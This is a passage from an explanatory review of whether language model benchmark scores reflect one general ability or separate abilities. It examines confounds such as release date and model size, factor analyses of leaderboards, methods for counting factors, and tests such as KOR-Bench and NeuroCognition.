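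### How much agreement release dates can produce

Suppose that coding and medical knowledge are unrelated abilities, except that newer models are better at both, and that release date accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each. Each ability then correlates with release date at √0.8, or 0.894. The correlation between the two abilities is 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80, about the same as Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category.

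The correlation depends on how far apart the release dates are. If each ability has a total variance of 1, with 0.80 from release date and 0.20 from everything else, the correlation is 0.80. If the variance of the dates falls to a tenth of its original value, release date contributes only 0.08, the total falls to 0.28, and the correlation falls to 0.08/0.28, or 0.29. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this happens when the period shrinks to about a third of its length, for example from six years to just under two.

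A general ability would produce a different pattern if models of the same age also differed in it. The last column of the table assumes that release date contributes 0.60 of the variance in each score, differences in general ability between models of the same age contribute 0.20, and factors specific to each test contribute the remaining 0.20. Both columns assume that releases are evenly spread over the period.

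| Period covered by the models | Correlation, unrelated abilities | Correlation, one general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 years | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2 years | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 6 months | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Across models released over six years, the correlations between tests look the same whether the tests measure unrelated abilities or one general ability. Across models released over six months, tests of unrelated abilities hardly correlate, while tests of one general ability still correlate at about 0.5. Models released close together are therefore much more useful than a long historical record for distinguishing the two cases, as long as they don't share some other advantage.

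Benchmarks cover very different periods. Epoch AI points out that its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while its data for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024. METR Time Horizons will therefore tend to show higher correlations than Fiction.liveBench, whatever either measures.

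The 80 per cent in the example is plausible for overall capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI service prices adjusted for quality, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. The link is weaker for single benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks, and release date explained between 47 per cent (GSM8K) and 72 per cent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. If release date were all that these benchmarks had in common, they would correlate at roughly 0.6.

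The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the five benchmarks, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.87. When Krakauer removed the trend over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it, the first component still accounted for 77 per cent, and the mean correlation was 0.71. (Krakauer compares the 0.71 with a raw mean of 0.82, but that is for a different set of eight benchmarks.) All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. Release date explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but this small set of 19 models gives no reason to think it explains most of the agreement.

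### Adjusting for parameter count

Kearns made a similar adjustment for size, using far more models. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, and covered 4,395 models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. All the models were tested on the same 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The tasks are multiple-choice, and the scoring program takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so no model loses points for a badly formatted answer.

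For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(log n − b))).

This is the item response formula with a slope a and a difficulty b, but it replaces ability with the logarithm of the parameter count n and includes a floor c, the score expected from random guessing. Size explained 52 per cent of the variance on Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to band and film names, but only 12 per cent on Web of Lies, a logic task about who is telling the truth.

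Kearns then subtracted each model's expected score from its actual score. The remainder is how much better or worse the model did than is typical for its size. The mean Spearman correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the remainders, with a few pairs slightly negative.

We can use these two figures to estimate roughly how much size contributes. If size accounts for a share s of the variance in every task, and the remainders correlate at 0.48, then the original scores should correlate at s + (1 − s) × 0.48. Setting this equal to 0.64 gives s = 0.31, which is within the range Kearns found for single tasks. If the tasks had only size in common, they would correlate at about 0.31, roughly half the observed 0.64.

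Scores on other tasks also predict performance on a new task much better than size does. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the best fifth of its scores from the pattern in the other four fifths. On a transformed scale, the mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using the principal components of the remaining tasks. Kearns's own method, which combines factors with size, had an error of 1.16, although its advantage over the principal components could be due to chance. Size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 tasks.

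So something other than size makes the task scores correlate, but it need not be a general ability. Parameter count is a crude measure of the work that goes into a model. One model with seven billion parameters may have trained on several times as much text as another of the same size, or on much better text. That could raise its scores on all 19 tasks, so the remainders would still correlate even if the abilities were separate.

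Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor found in earlier studies is a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks share. Size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and allowed for S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

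But the dominant factor broke up even when size was left out. When Kearns allowed for S-shaped curves without including size, the three factors' shares were almost the same as with size included, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The new factors also follow size, one of them more closely than the old factor did. Kearns's method allows the factors to correlate, so a general dimension could still be present in those correlations. The evidence therefore does not show that the general factor reflects only size.

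The three factors show what separate abilities that grow with size might look like. The first, which covers counting and simple formulas, improves in fairly small models. The second, which covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, improves in larger models. The third appears mainly in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. But a single ability could produce much the same sequence if counting is easy, sarcasm is harder and tasks with many steps are hardest.

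### Six structures for one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the same leaderboard using the models' answers to individual questions. They covered 4,287 models and all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, the hardest problems from MATH, and MuSR, which requires a model to piece together information from long stories. Most of these models are also in Kearns's data, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

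Hardy and colleagues compared six accounts of how the benchmarks might be related. They repeatedly drew small sets of questions and checked how well each account reproduced the correlations between answers. The misfit column gives RMSEA, a standard measure of error (lower is better). The last column gives the AUC on answers left out of the fit (higher is better).

| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction (AUC) |
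|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | a separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | one ability behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | a general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | one ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | a general ability, plus an unrelated extra factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
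| Correlated bifactor | the same, with extra factors that may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The first structure predicts answers well but misses the correlations between benchmarks because it assumes they are zero. The last reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers poorly, a sign that it partly fits noise. Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure as the best compromise.

Even so, the extra factors may not closely match what the benchmarks are meant to measure. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mix of all six, the bifactor structure fit only slightly worse, with misfit rising from about 0.05 to 0.06. Much of what questions share beyond the general factor is therefore not specific to any one benchmark.

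The general factor follows size closely. A tenfold increase in parameters raises a model's score on it by 1.05 units. The same increase changes the model's scores on five of the six extra factors by only −0.08 to 0.13, but raises its score on MMLU-Pro's extra factor by 0.52.

A bifactor analysis assigns to the general factor whatever raises all the benchmarks together, which would include the common rise if larger models simply had more of six unrelated abilities. This result therefore doesn't prove that larger models have more of a general ability. Hardy and colleagues warn against causal readings of their estimates. They also note that the bifactor structure tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has established whether it does so for language models.

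Leaderboard scores also reflect training effort. Who submitted a model accounts for about 9 per cent of all the variation in scores, compared with 4 per cent for the model's underlying architecture. Contributors differ in their data, computing power and training methods. The advantage is mostly general, with some contributors producing models that do better on nearly every benchmark. Differences in how well a contributor's models do on particular benchmarks add a little less than 4 per cent. The general advantage would arise if some contributors worked harder on everything, but also if they were better at raising one general ability.

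Training models to follow instructions in a chat format has a much more selective effect. These models score 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, but about 1 unit lower on the factor specific to MuSR and slightly lower on the general factor. This looks more like the contingent world, in which models improve at the abilities developers train for. However, the comparison relies on contributors' descriptions of their own models, and the quality of those descriptions is unknown.

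### Thousands of entries, far fewer independent models

The entries on a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models are not all independent, because many are variants of a small number of base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out. Some are fine-tunes, which have had additional training. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models, or quantizations, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory.

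Suppose a leaderboard contained a hundred variants of one strong base model and a hundred of one weak base model. Every pair of benchmarks would correlate highly, because the strong group would be ahead on all of them. But the data would essentially be one comparison between two base models, which might differ in size, age and training budget all at once.

The number of entries also makes the results look more precise than they are. If two tests were unrelated, their observed correlation across 4,395 independent models would fall within about 0.03 of zero 95 per cent of the time. If the entries behaved like only 50 independent models, that margin would be about 0.28. Kearns kept almost every model on the leaderboard, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is less certain than the sample size suggests. Hardy and colleagues found that the link between size and the general factor remained strong after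 they allowed for differences between contributors. This only partly addresses the problem, because different contributors often start from the same base model.

### Models released in the same period

Krakauer divided models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding benchmark HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
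|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

If unrelated abilities rose together only because models improve over time, they should hardly correlate among models released within six months of one another. Across the seven models from mid-2024, scores correlate at 0.73 on average, so release date can't be the whole explanation. Krakauer regards this correlation as the strongest evidence that the general factor is more than a statistical by-product of progress.

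Comparing models of the same age controls for release date but not for the amount of training, because such models can still differ enormously in size and cost. Anthropic's Claude 3, for instance, came out in early 2024 in three versions, from the small Haiku to the large Opus. If Opus beats Haiku on all four benchmarks, release date is not the reason, but the amount of training could be.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. In 2023 and early 2024, developers all took much the same approach, using larger models and more data, so their models improved on everything together. Later they began to specialize, for example in models that work through long chains of reasoning, and the first component shrank. If Krakauer is right, the earlier agreement came largely from that shared approach, which would favour the contingent world.

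The figures are too weak to establish such a fall. The 64 per cent share comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component's share reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. It would reach that level more often with four models, but Krakauer did not attempt the test for that group. By then, the best models were also close to the maximum score on some benchmarks, which lowers correlations whatever the reason the benchmarks agree.

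The evidence for the earlier part of the decline is slightly stronger. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in the second period and 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. A share of 77 per cent corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.71 between benchmarks. But a single correlation of 0.71 among seven models has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, so the two periods may not differ at all.

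### When an adjustment removes the ability itself

A more basic problem is that removing the effect of size or release date may also remove the general ability being tested for. Suppose someone wants to know whether general fitness explains why good runners also tend to be good cyclists, and compares only people who train equally because training affects both sports. Training improves running and cycling partly by making people fitter, so holding it constant removes much of the difference in fitness that the comparison was supposed to detect.

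Larger language models may have more general ability because they are larger. If so, adjusting for size removes much of that ability, and the correlations between benchmarks fall even if the ability causes all of the agreement. Zhu (2026) raises this point in *One Capability or Many?* about an adjustment for release date. The adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error for that drop includes no change.

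The adjustment can settle little, because both columns in the table below reproduce Kearns's figures exactly. The total variance of each task is set to 1.

| Source of variance | One general ability | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Size, 0.31 | raises the general ability | raises each ability separately |
| Other shared influences, 0.33 | differences in general ability that size doesn't explain | better data and more training for every ability |
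| Specific to each task, 0.36 | task-specific skill and error | task-specific skill and error |
| Correlation before adjustment | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlation after adjustment | 0.33/0.69 = 0.48 | 0.33/0.69 = 0.48 |

The adjusted correlation could understate general ability, because adjusting for size also removed some real ability. It could also overstate general ability, because parameter count misses other advantages that some models have on every task. Even a correlation of zero would not have ruled out a general ability, since size might determine it completely.

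### Tests that avoid the problem

One way around this is to keep size in the analysis and compare models that became equally good in different ways. A large model from 2023 and a small one from 2025, for example, might be equally good at mathematics. If a single ability determines scores on all the benchmarks, the two should also do equally well on a test of obscure facts. If knowledge depends more on size and mathematics more on recent training methods, the large, older model should score higher on that test.

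This comparison requires good measurements because a mathematics score contains error. When two models have the same score, the larger one will often actually be stronger, so it will do better on the second test even if there is only one ability. Researchers would need several tests for each ability and a statistical model that separates ability from error.

Hardy and colleagues' result for MMLU-Pro comes close to such a test. If two models score the same on the general factor but one has ten times as many parameters, the larger model should score 0.52 units higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro. Size therefore seems to improve something the general factor doesn't capture, and factual knowledge is the most plausible candidate. The estimate varied considerably with the questions drawn, and the benchmark's format could explain some of the effect. Still, the result is hard to explain if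 size only raises a single ability, and the over-adjustment objection doesn't apply to it.

The unfamiliar benchmark that Epoch AI proposes could rule out deliberate work on each ability as the reason benchmarks rank models alike. It could not rule out size, because a larger model may learn more of an obscure skill simply by retaining more of its training text.

A developer could test this by training two models of the same size, with the same amount of computation, but replacing part of one model's general text with mathematics. If the abilities are separate, that model should be better at mathematics than the other and, if anything, worse at the subjects it had less training on. If the abilities depend on a general one, it should also be better at tasks that have nothing to do with mathematics, provided that mathematics is good training for the general ability.

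Researchers could also train many copies of one model with the same size, date, data and budget, varying only the random starting values and the order of the training text. If the copies that were better at coding were also better at geography, none of the shared factors could explain it. However, the copies might differ so little that only very long tests could rank them reliably. Even if the copies showed no such pattern, models could still have a general ability that size and data fully determine.

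## What separate abilities remain once the general factor is removed

Benchmarks agree strongly, but not perfectly. If the disagreements reflect real differences in reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, separate scores are worth reporting, but if they are noise, a single index captures all the useful information in the benchmarks. Researchers have looked for real differences by counting the factors in a table of scores, checking whether several scores predict better than one, and building tests meant to isolate a single ability. They have found between one and eight factors, partly because they use different counting rules. Several scores predict slightly better than one, but the information they add does not match the labels "reasoning", "knowledge" and "comprehension".

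### Three factors in 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first factor analyses of language models. It uses HELM's published scores for 29 models on 27 tasks. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, and many are different sizes of the same model, such as GPT-3. The mean Pearson correlation between tasks was 0.56, well below the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac later found.

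Three factors explained 82 per cent of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts ordinary text). Knowledge did not get a factor of its own. WikiFact, which tests recall of facts, loaded at 0.82 on comprehension. TruthfulQA, which the researchers had labelled as knowledge, loaded at 1.03 on reasoning. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate with one another.)

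| Pair of factors | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.53 |

These correlations give a rough estimate of how much of reasoning remains once the general factor is removed. If one general factor produced all three correlations, each would be the product of two loadings, and comprehension's loading would be √(0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22), or 1.00. The general factor would then be the same as comprehension. Reasoning would share 0.51², or 26 per cent, of its variance with that factor, and the other 74 per cent would be separate. But the intervals are so wide that reasoning and comprehension could share as little as 4 per cent of their variance or as much as 53 per cent.

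The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which account for 78 per cent of the variation in the reasoning scores. They score 3.58 and 3.11, the next model scores 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models score below zero. Any task on which those two did unusually well would load on this factor, whatever it tested. That may be why the bias benchmark BBQ loads at 1.01 and a test of recognizing toxic comments at 0.83, while the LSAT logic puzzles load at only 0.46.

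Language modelling may instead form a separate factor because its main tasks measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it answers questions correctly. Training to follow instructions correlated with lower scores on this factor (−0.50) and higher scores on reasoning (0.44), since that training shifts a model away from simply continuing a text.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fits poorly. Its RMSEA is 0.26, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for the structures that Hardy and colleagues tested on a much larger leaderboard. A second, Bayesian analysis gave much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it could not remove the influence of the two InstructGPT models.

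### How the counting rule changes the number of factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to 60 models and 44 benchmarks. It finds eight factors, but Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data.

A researcher can split any table of correlations into as many components as there are tests. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures, measured so that each test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for twelve tests add up to 12. The rules for deciding how many factors to keep differ in how large an eigenvalue must be, or how much a factor must improve the model's fit to the data.

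| Data | Rule | What the rule keeps | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Hull method | the number that best balances fit against simplicity | 3 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | Kaiser's rule, with a threshold for total variance | eigenvalues above 1 | 8 |
| Zhu | Kaiser's rule | eigenvalues above 1 | 1 |
| Zhu | parallel analysis | eigenvalues larger than random data would nearly always give | 1 |
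| Zhu | Bayesian information criterion | the number with the best fit after a penalty for each extra parameter | 4 |

Kaiser's rule keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor that captures less variance than a single test hardly summarizes anything. With many tests and few models, however, chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Suppose 44 benchmarks measured one ability plus noise, and every pair correlated at 0.50. For 60 models, random matrix theory predicts about seven more eigenvalues above 1, so the rule would keep about eight factors. If the pairs correlated at 0.73, it would usually keep just one. The eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills* may be real, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

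### One factor that predicts less well than several

Zhu counted factors and tested predictions on the same scores, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main analyses use the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79.

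The study tests whether four "economic" benchmarks, which cover professional work or tool use, measure something distinct from the other eight, which cover science, factual knowledge, coding, long documents and instruction following. The same question arises for any group of benchmarks with a shared label, although the study does not directly test reasoning against knowledge or comprehension. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

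Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data of the same shape would rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Adjusting for release date still left one factor, so the analysis did not support a separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

After that adjustment, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points (interval −5.3 to 32.7), just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. With only one configuration per model, it fell by 24.1 points.

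Zhu also extracted three factors from the date-adjusted scores, although parallel analysis did not support that many. They loosely resemble practical work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loads at 0.69 on the work factor and only 0.12 on the knowledge factor. IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, loads at 0.86 on the knowledge factor. The reasoning factor consists mainly of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, which loads at 0.99. Most models score near zero on CritPt and a few score much higher, so a handful of strong models may again have produced a "reasoning" factor.

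Replacing scores with ranks reduces the weight of such extreme results. When Zhu ranked the unadjusted scores, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 94.5 per cent. The other factors therefore mainly reflect the size of the gaps between models' scores rather than the order of the models.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One prediction used the plain average of those eleven, and another used three factors. Zhu computed the factors only from the models used to fit the prediction, so the models being predicted could not influence them. Both predictions used ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero to avoid fitting noise. For comparison, the first row of the table uses no benchmark scores. It comes from a different method, the most accurate of four for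 predicting without those scores.

| Predictors | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

The three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). Unexplained variance fell from about 23 to 19 per cent. If scores are normally distributed, the share of model pairs that the prediction orders correctly rises from about 84 to 86 per cent. The gain is small, but it was almost the same with one configuration per model, and it was positive for any number of factors from two to five.

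Three of the four economic benchmarks improved clearly on their own. The other eight benchmarks also improved, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information is not specific to economic work. Some of that information may come from near-duplicate benchmarks. For example, when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the eleven predictors still included Terminal-Bench Hard, another version of the same test.

The result reversed with random forests and gradient boosting, which sort models into groups by cut-off scores and predict a value for each group. The three factors increased the squared error of these methods by 0.23 and 0.18, respectively. This is weak evidence against separate abilities, because both methods were already less accurate than ridge regression when they used the plain average, and 96 models are few for learning cut-offs on three variables. However, it does mean that the gain depends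 on the method.

The gain could also come from curved relationships between benchmarks that all measure one ability. For example, three models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 on the item response curve would score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and 2, 12 and 50 per cent on one with a difficulty of 4. The second model beats the first by 38 points on the easy benchmark and 10 on the hard one, while the third beats the second by 10 and 38. No straight line fits all three pairs of scores, but a linear regression with several factors can approximate the curve. Zhu found that transforming scores to straighten such curves raised the first factor's share to 91.8 per cent, but did not report the predictive test on the transformed scores.

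### How both verdicts can hold

Zhu explains that the two tests set different standards, and that 96 configurations are few for counting factors but enough to detect a small gain in prediction. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. To count as a factor, the second would have needed to reach 1.57, or 64 per cent of that remainder. The threshold is so high because it comes from unrelated random numbers, which have no dominant first factor to use up the variance.

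The second eigenvalue was 0.91. In a sample of 96, it would be about 0.40 if the remaining variance were noise spread evenly over the benchmarks. Some benchmarks therefore probably share something beyond the general factor, although extreme scores and repeated entries for the same model could explain part of the difference.

A small shared ability can improve predictions without adding a factor to the count. Suppose the general factor accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in each of twelve benchmarks, and four of them share another 5 per cent. That adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 to an eigenvalue, far too little to reach 1.57. But predicting one of the four from the other three could recover up to 0.05 of its variance, more than the gain of 0.037 that Zhu found.

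So separate scores may contain information that a single index lacks, even when parallel analysis finds only one factor. But we can't tell from better prediction which abilities that information concerns. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues found that their benchmark-specific factors fitted only slightly better than factors for random mixtures of questions.

### A reasoning test that needs little knowledge

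Most benchmarks mix abilities, so a separate reasoning ability could exist without showing up in their scores. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate reasoning from knowledge by testing models on rules they would not have seen before. Its 125 rules, with ten questions on each, cover invented mathematical operators, logic, ciphers, puzzles and fictional worlds. One question, set in the world of *Attack on Titan*, concerns the best way to preserve food for a long time. A model that relies on everyday knowledge would choose refrigeration, but the correct answer is the "Iceburst Stone", which the accompanying text describes as extremely cold.

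Ma and colleagues checked whether models could answer without seeing the rules. GPT-4o got 13 per cent of the questions right without the rules and 58 per cent with them. On the fictional worlds, it gave the real-world answer 82 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the benchmark requires models to use new information and not just recall facts.

It is less clear that the benchmark ranks models differently from knowledge tests. Across 21 models, its scores correlated more strongly with MMLU-Pro than with any of the other five benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Ma and colleagues see this as support for their design because many MMLU-Pro problems require calculation. But they also list MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that depend on knowledge, so a high correlation with it cannot show that a test has isolated reasoning. The models also ranged widely in size,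 which would make almost any two benchmarks agree.

The results for individual categories suggest that reasoning itself is not one ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models.

| Category | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operators | 88.8 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Logic | 63.2 | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Ciphers | 82.8 | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| Puzzles | 36.8 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
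| Fictional worlds | 92.8 | 91.2 | 88.8 |

o1-preview beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost 50 points on ciphers but trails it by four on logic, a gap that could be sampling error with 250 questions per category. If a single reasoning ability explained the cipher result, o1-preview should also lead clearly on logic, where both models have plenty of room to improve. More likely, o1-preview does well on ciphers because they require careful execution of many steps, which suits a model trained to work through problems at length. An overall "reasoning" score would hide this difference between ciphers and logic.

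### Tests borrowed from neuropsychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces *NeuroCognition*, a benchmark that adapts three tests psychologists use on people. In the first, Raven's matrices, a model works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes it should have ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, so it has to detect the change from feedback.

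The researchers tested ten models and calculated Pearson correlations with other benchmarks. The 95 per cent intervals below are calculated from the number of models using the usual approximation.

| Comparison | Models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three tests / average of 11 standard benchmarks | 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Matrices as images / average of 11 standard benchmarks | 10 | 0.09 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
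| Matrices as images / ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Box search / questions about a long text | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Card sorting / switching between tasks | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

Together, the three tests rank models much as ordinary benchmarks do. Only the image version of the matrices seems to measure a separate ability. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, solved 49 per cent of those puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28 per cent. Three models scored close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. People average 81 per cent.

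The high correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is only weak evidence that both tests measure abstract visual reasoning, because it depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 while the other five models scored between 5 and 10 per cent. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation is about 0.65, and five models are too few to rule out chance. Two of the ten models took the matrices test with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have changed their rankings.

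Even if the image test does measure a separate ability, it may be the ability to read images rather than to reason about patterns. GPT-5 scored 54 per cent on a multiple-choice version made from strings of letters, digits and symbols, almost twice its score on the images, although people found the strings harder. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the text and image versions should correlate more with each other than with tests of other abilities. Without that evidence, the low correlation of 0.09 may be a method effect, caused by the image format rather than by a distinct reasoning ability.

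### What commonsense benchmarks predict

If a label such as "social reasoning" describes a real ability, a benchmark with that label should predict performance on other tasks that need social reasoning better than a general index does. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for four commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They gave 23 open-weight models these benchmarks, revised versions of them, three control benchmarks of grammar and academic subjects, and eight further tasks. The further tasks included recognizing sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, tracking a person's mistaken beliefs (False Beliefs) and judging sequences of physical events (TRIP). They scored every test in a similar way, using the probability the model gave each answer.

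The four original benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.92 on average. This casts doubt on the much lower correlations reported by Zan and colleagues, such as 0.06 between Social IQA and Physical IQA. Their models all had fewer than ten billion parameters, while the models here have 1 to 72 billion, but the narrower range is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If model size were all the benchmarks had in common, and its variance fell to a quarter, a correlation of 0.92 would fall only to 0.23/(0.23 + 0.08), or 0.74. Inconsistent testing is a more likely cause, because Zan and colleagues compiled existing scores. This weakens their evidence that commonsense reasoning consists of unrelated abilities.

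The benchmarks predicted some of the further tasks better than others. They correlated positively with False Beliefs and TRIP, but several correlations with a test of implied meaning were negative. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with the 7.7 places expected if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated. Some tasks had very few items (31 in one case), which makes rankings unstable, but some tasks with more than a hundred items also correlated weakly with the benchmarks.

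Gevers and Daelemans then removed the influence of model size, model family and the control benchmarks. No correlation remained statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 23 models and so many controls, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

They also predicted each model family's results from the other five families. Adding commonsense scores to size and the control benchmarks helped most with False Beliefs and TRIP. For accuracy on False Beliefs, the share of variance explained rose from −0.283 to 0.483, where a negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing the mean. For TRIP, the share rose from about 0.04 to 0.45. Commonsense scores therefore seem to contain some information that the controls lack, at least for these two tasks.

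That information does not match the benchmarks' labels. Overall, social benchmarks paired with social tasks, and benchmarks about events or physical objects paired with physical tasks, correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs. Revised benchmarks, whose makers had removed or rewritten flawed items, did not predict the tasks better than the originals. In one case, the original WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with False Beliefs, while WinoWhat, a paraphrased version, correlated at only 0.35.

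### How to check an index against real work

Most of the tasks in these studies are benchmarks, so the studies can't show how much an index misses in ordinary use. Zhu leaves open whether even benchmarks of professional work predict how models do on real tasks. Experts could test this by grading models' work on real tasks and comparing the grades with an index. If two models tied on the index but their grades differed by 17 points out of 100, the index would have missed that difference.

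The index would not have helped someone choose between these two models for that work. The gap could reflect an ability the index misses, but it could also reflect a style of work the graders prefer or the tasks they chose.

Two models are too few to judge how well the index predicts work scores in general. Suppose the index correlates with work scores at 0.88, about as well as the plain average predicted the economic benchmarks in Zhu's data, and that work scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference in work scores between two models with the same index would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.88²)), or about 10 points. Roughly one such pair in eleven would differ by 17 points or more, so a gap that large is compatible with an index that usually predicts well.

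Comparing two models also cannot show whether the difference comes from reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, because any ability in which the better model happens to be stronger could explain it. The graders would have to assess work from many more models and check whether separate scores for those abilities predicted its quality better than the index did.

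## Whether training for one task changes results on others

Researchers can test whether improving one ability improves others by changing a model's training, which correlations among finished models cannot show. If researchers train one copy of a model on algebra and leave another copy alone, the copies still have the same size, date and earlier training, so any difference in their answers about history must come from the algebra training.

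Suppose the algebra questions are multiple-choice. The table shows what should happen on three other tests, depending on what the training improves.

| Test after the training | A general ability improves | Skill with the format improves | Only algebra improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, free response | higher | unchanged | higher |
| History, multiple choice | higher | higher | unchanged |
| History, free response | higher | unchanged | unchanged |

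If training a model on algebra raised its score on free-response history, that would be good evidence that the two subjects share something. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that they don't, because the training may have improved algebra without improving the general ability. Training can also overwrite earlier learning, so scores may fall even when abilities are connected.

### The same preparation for every model

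Released models differ widely in how much they were trained on questions like those in benchmarks. If one developer includes thousands of paraphrase questions in its training data and another includes none, the second developer's model may do worse on a paraphrase test even if it is better at most other things. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) reduced this difference by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions, then testing it on separate questions from the same benchmark.

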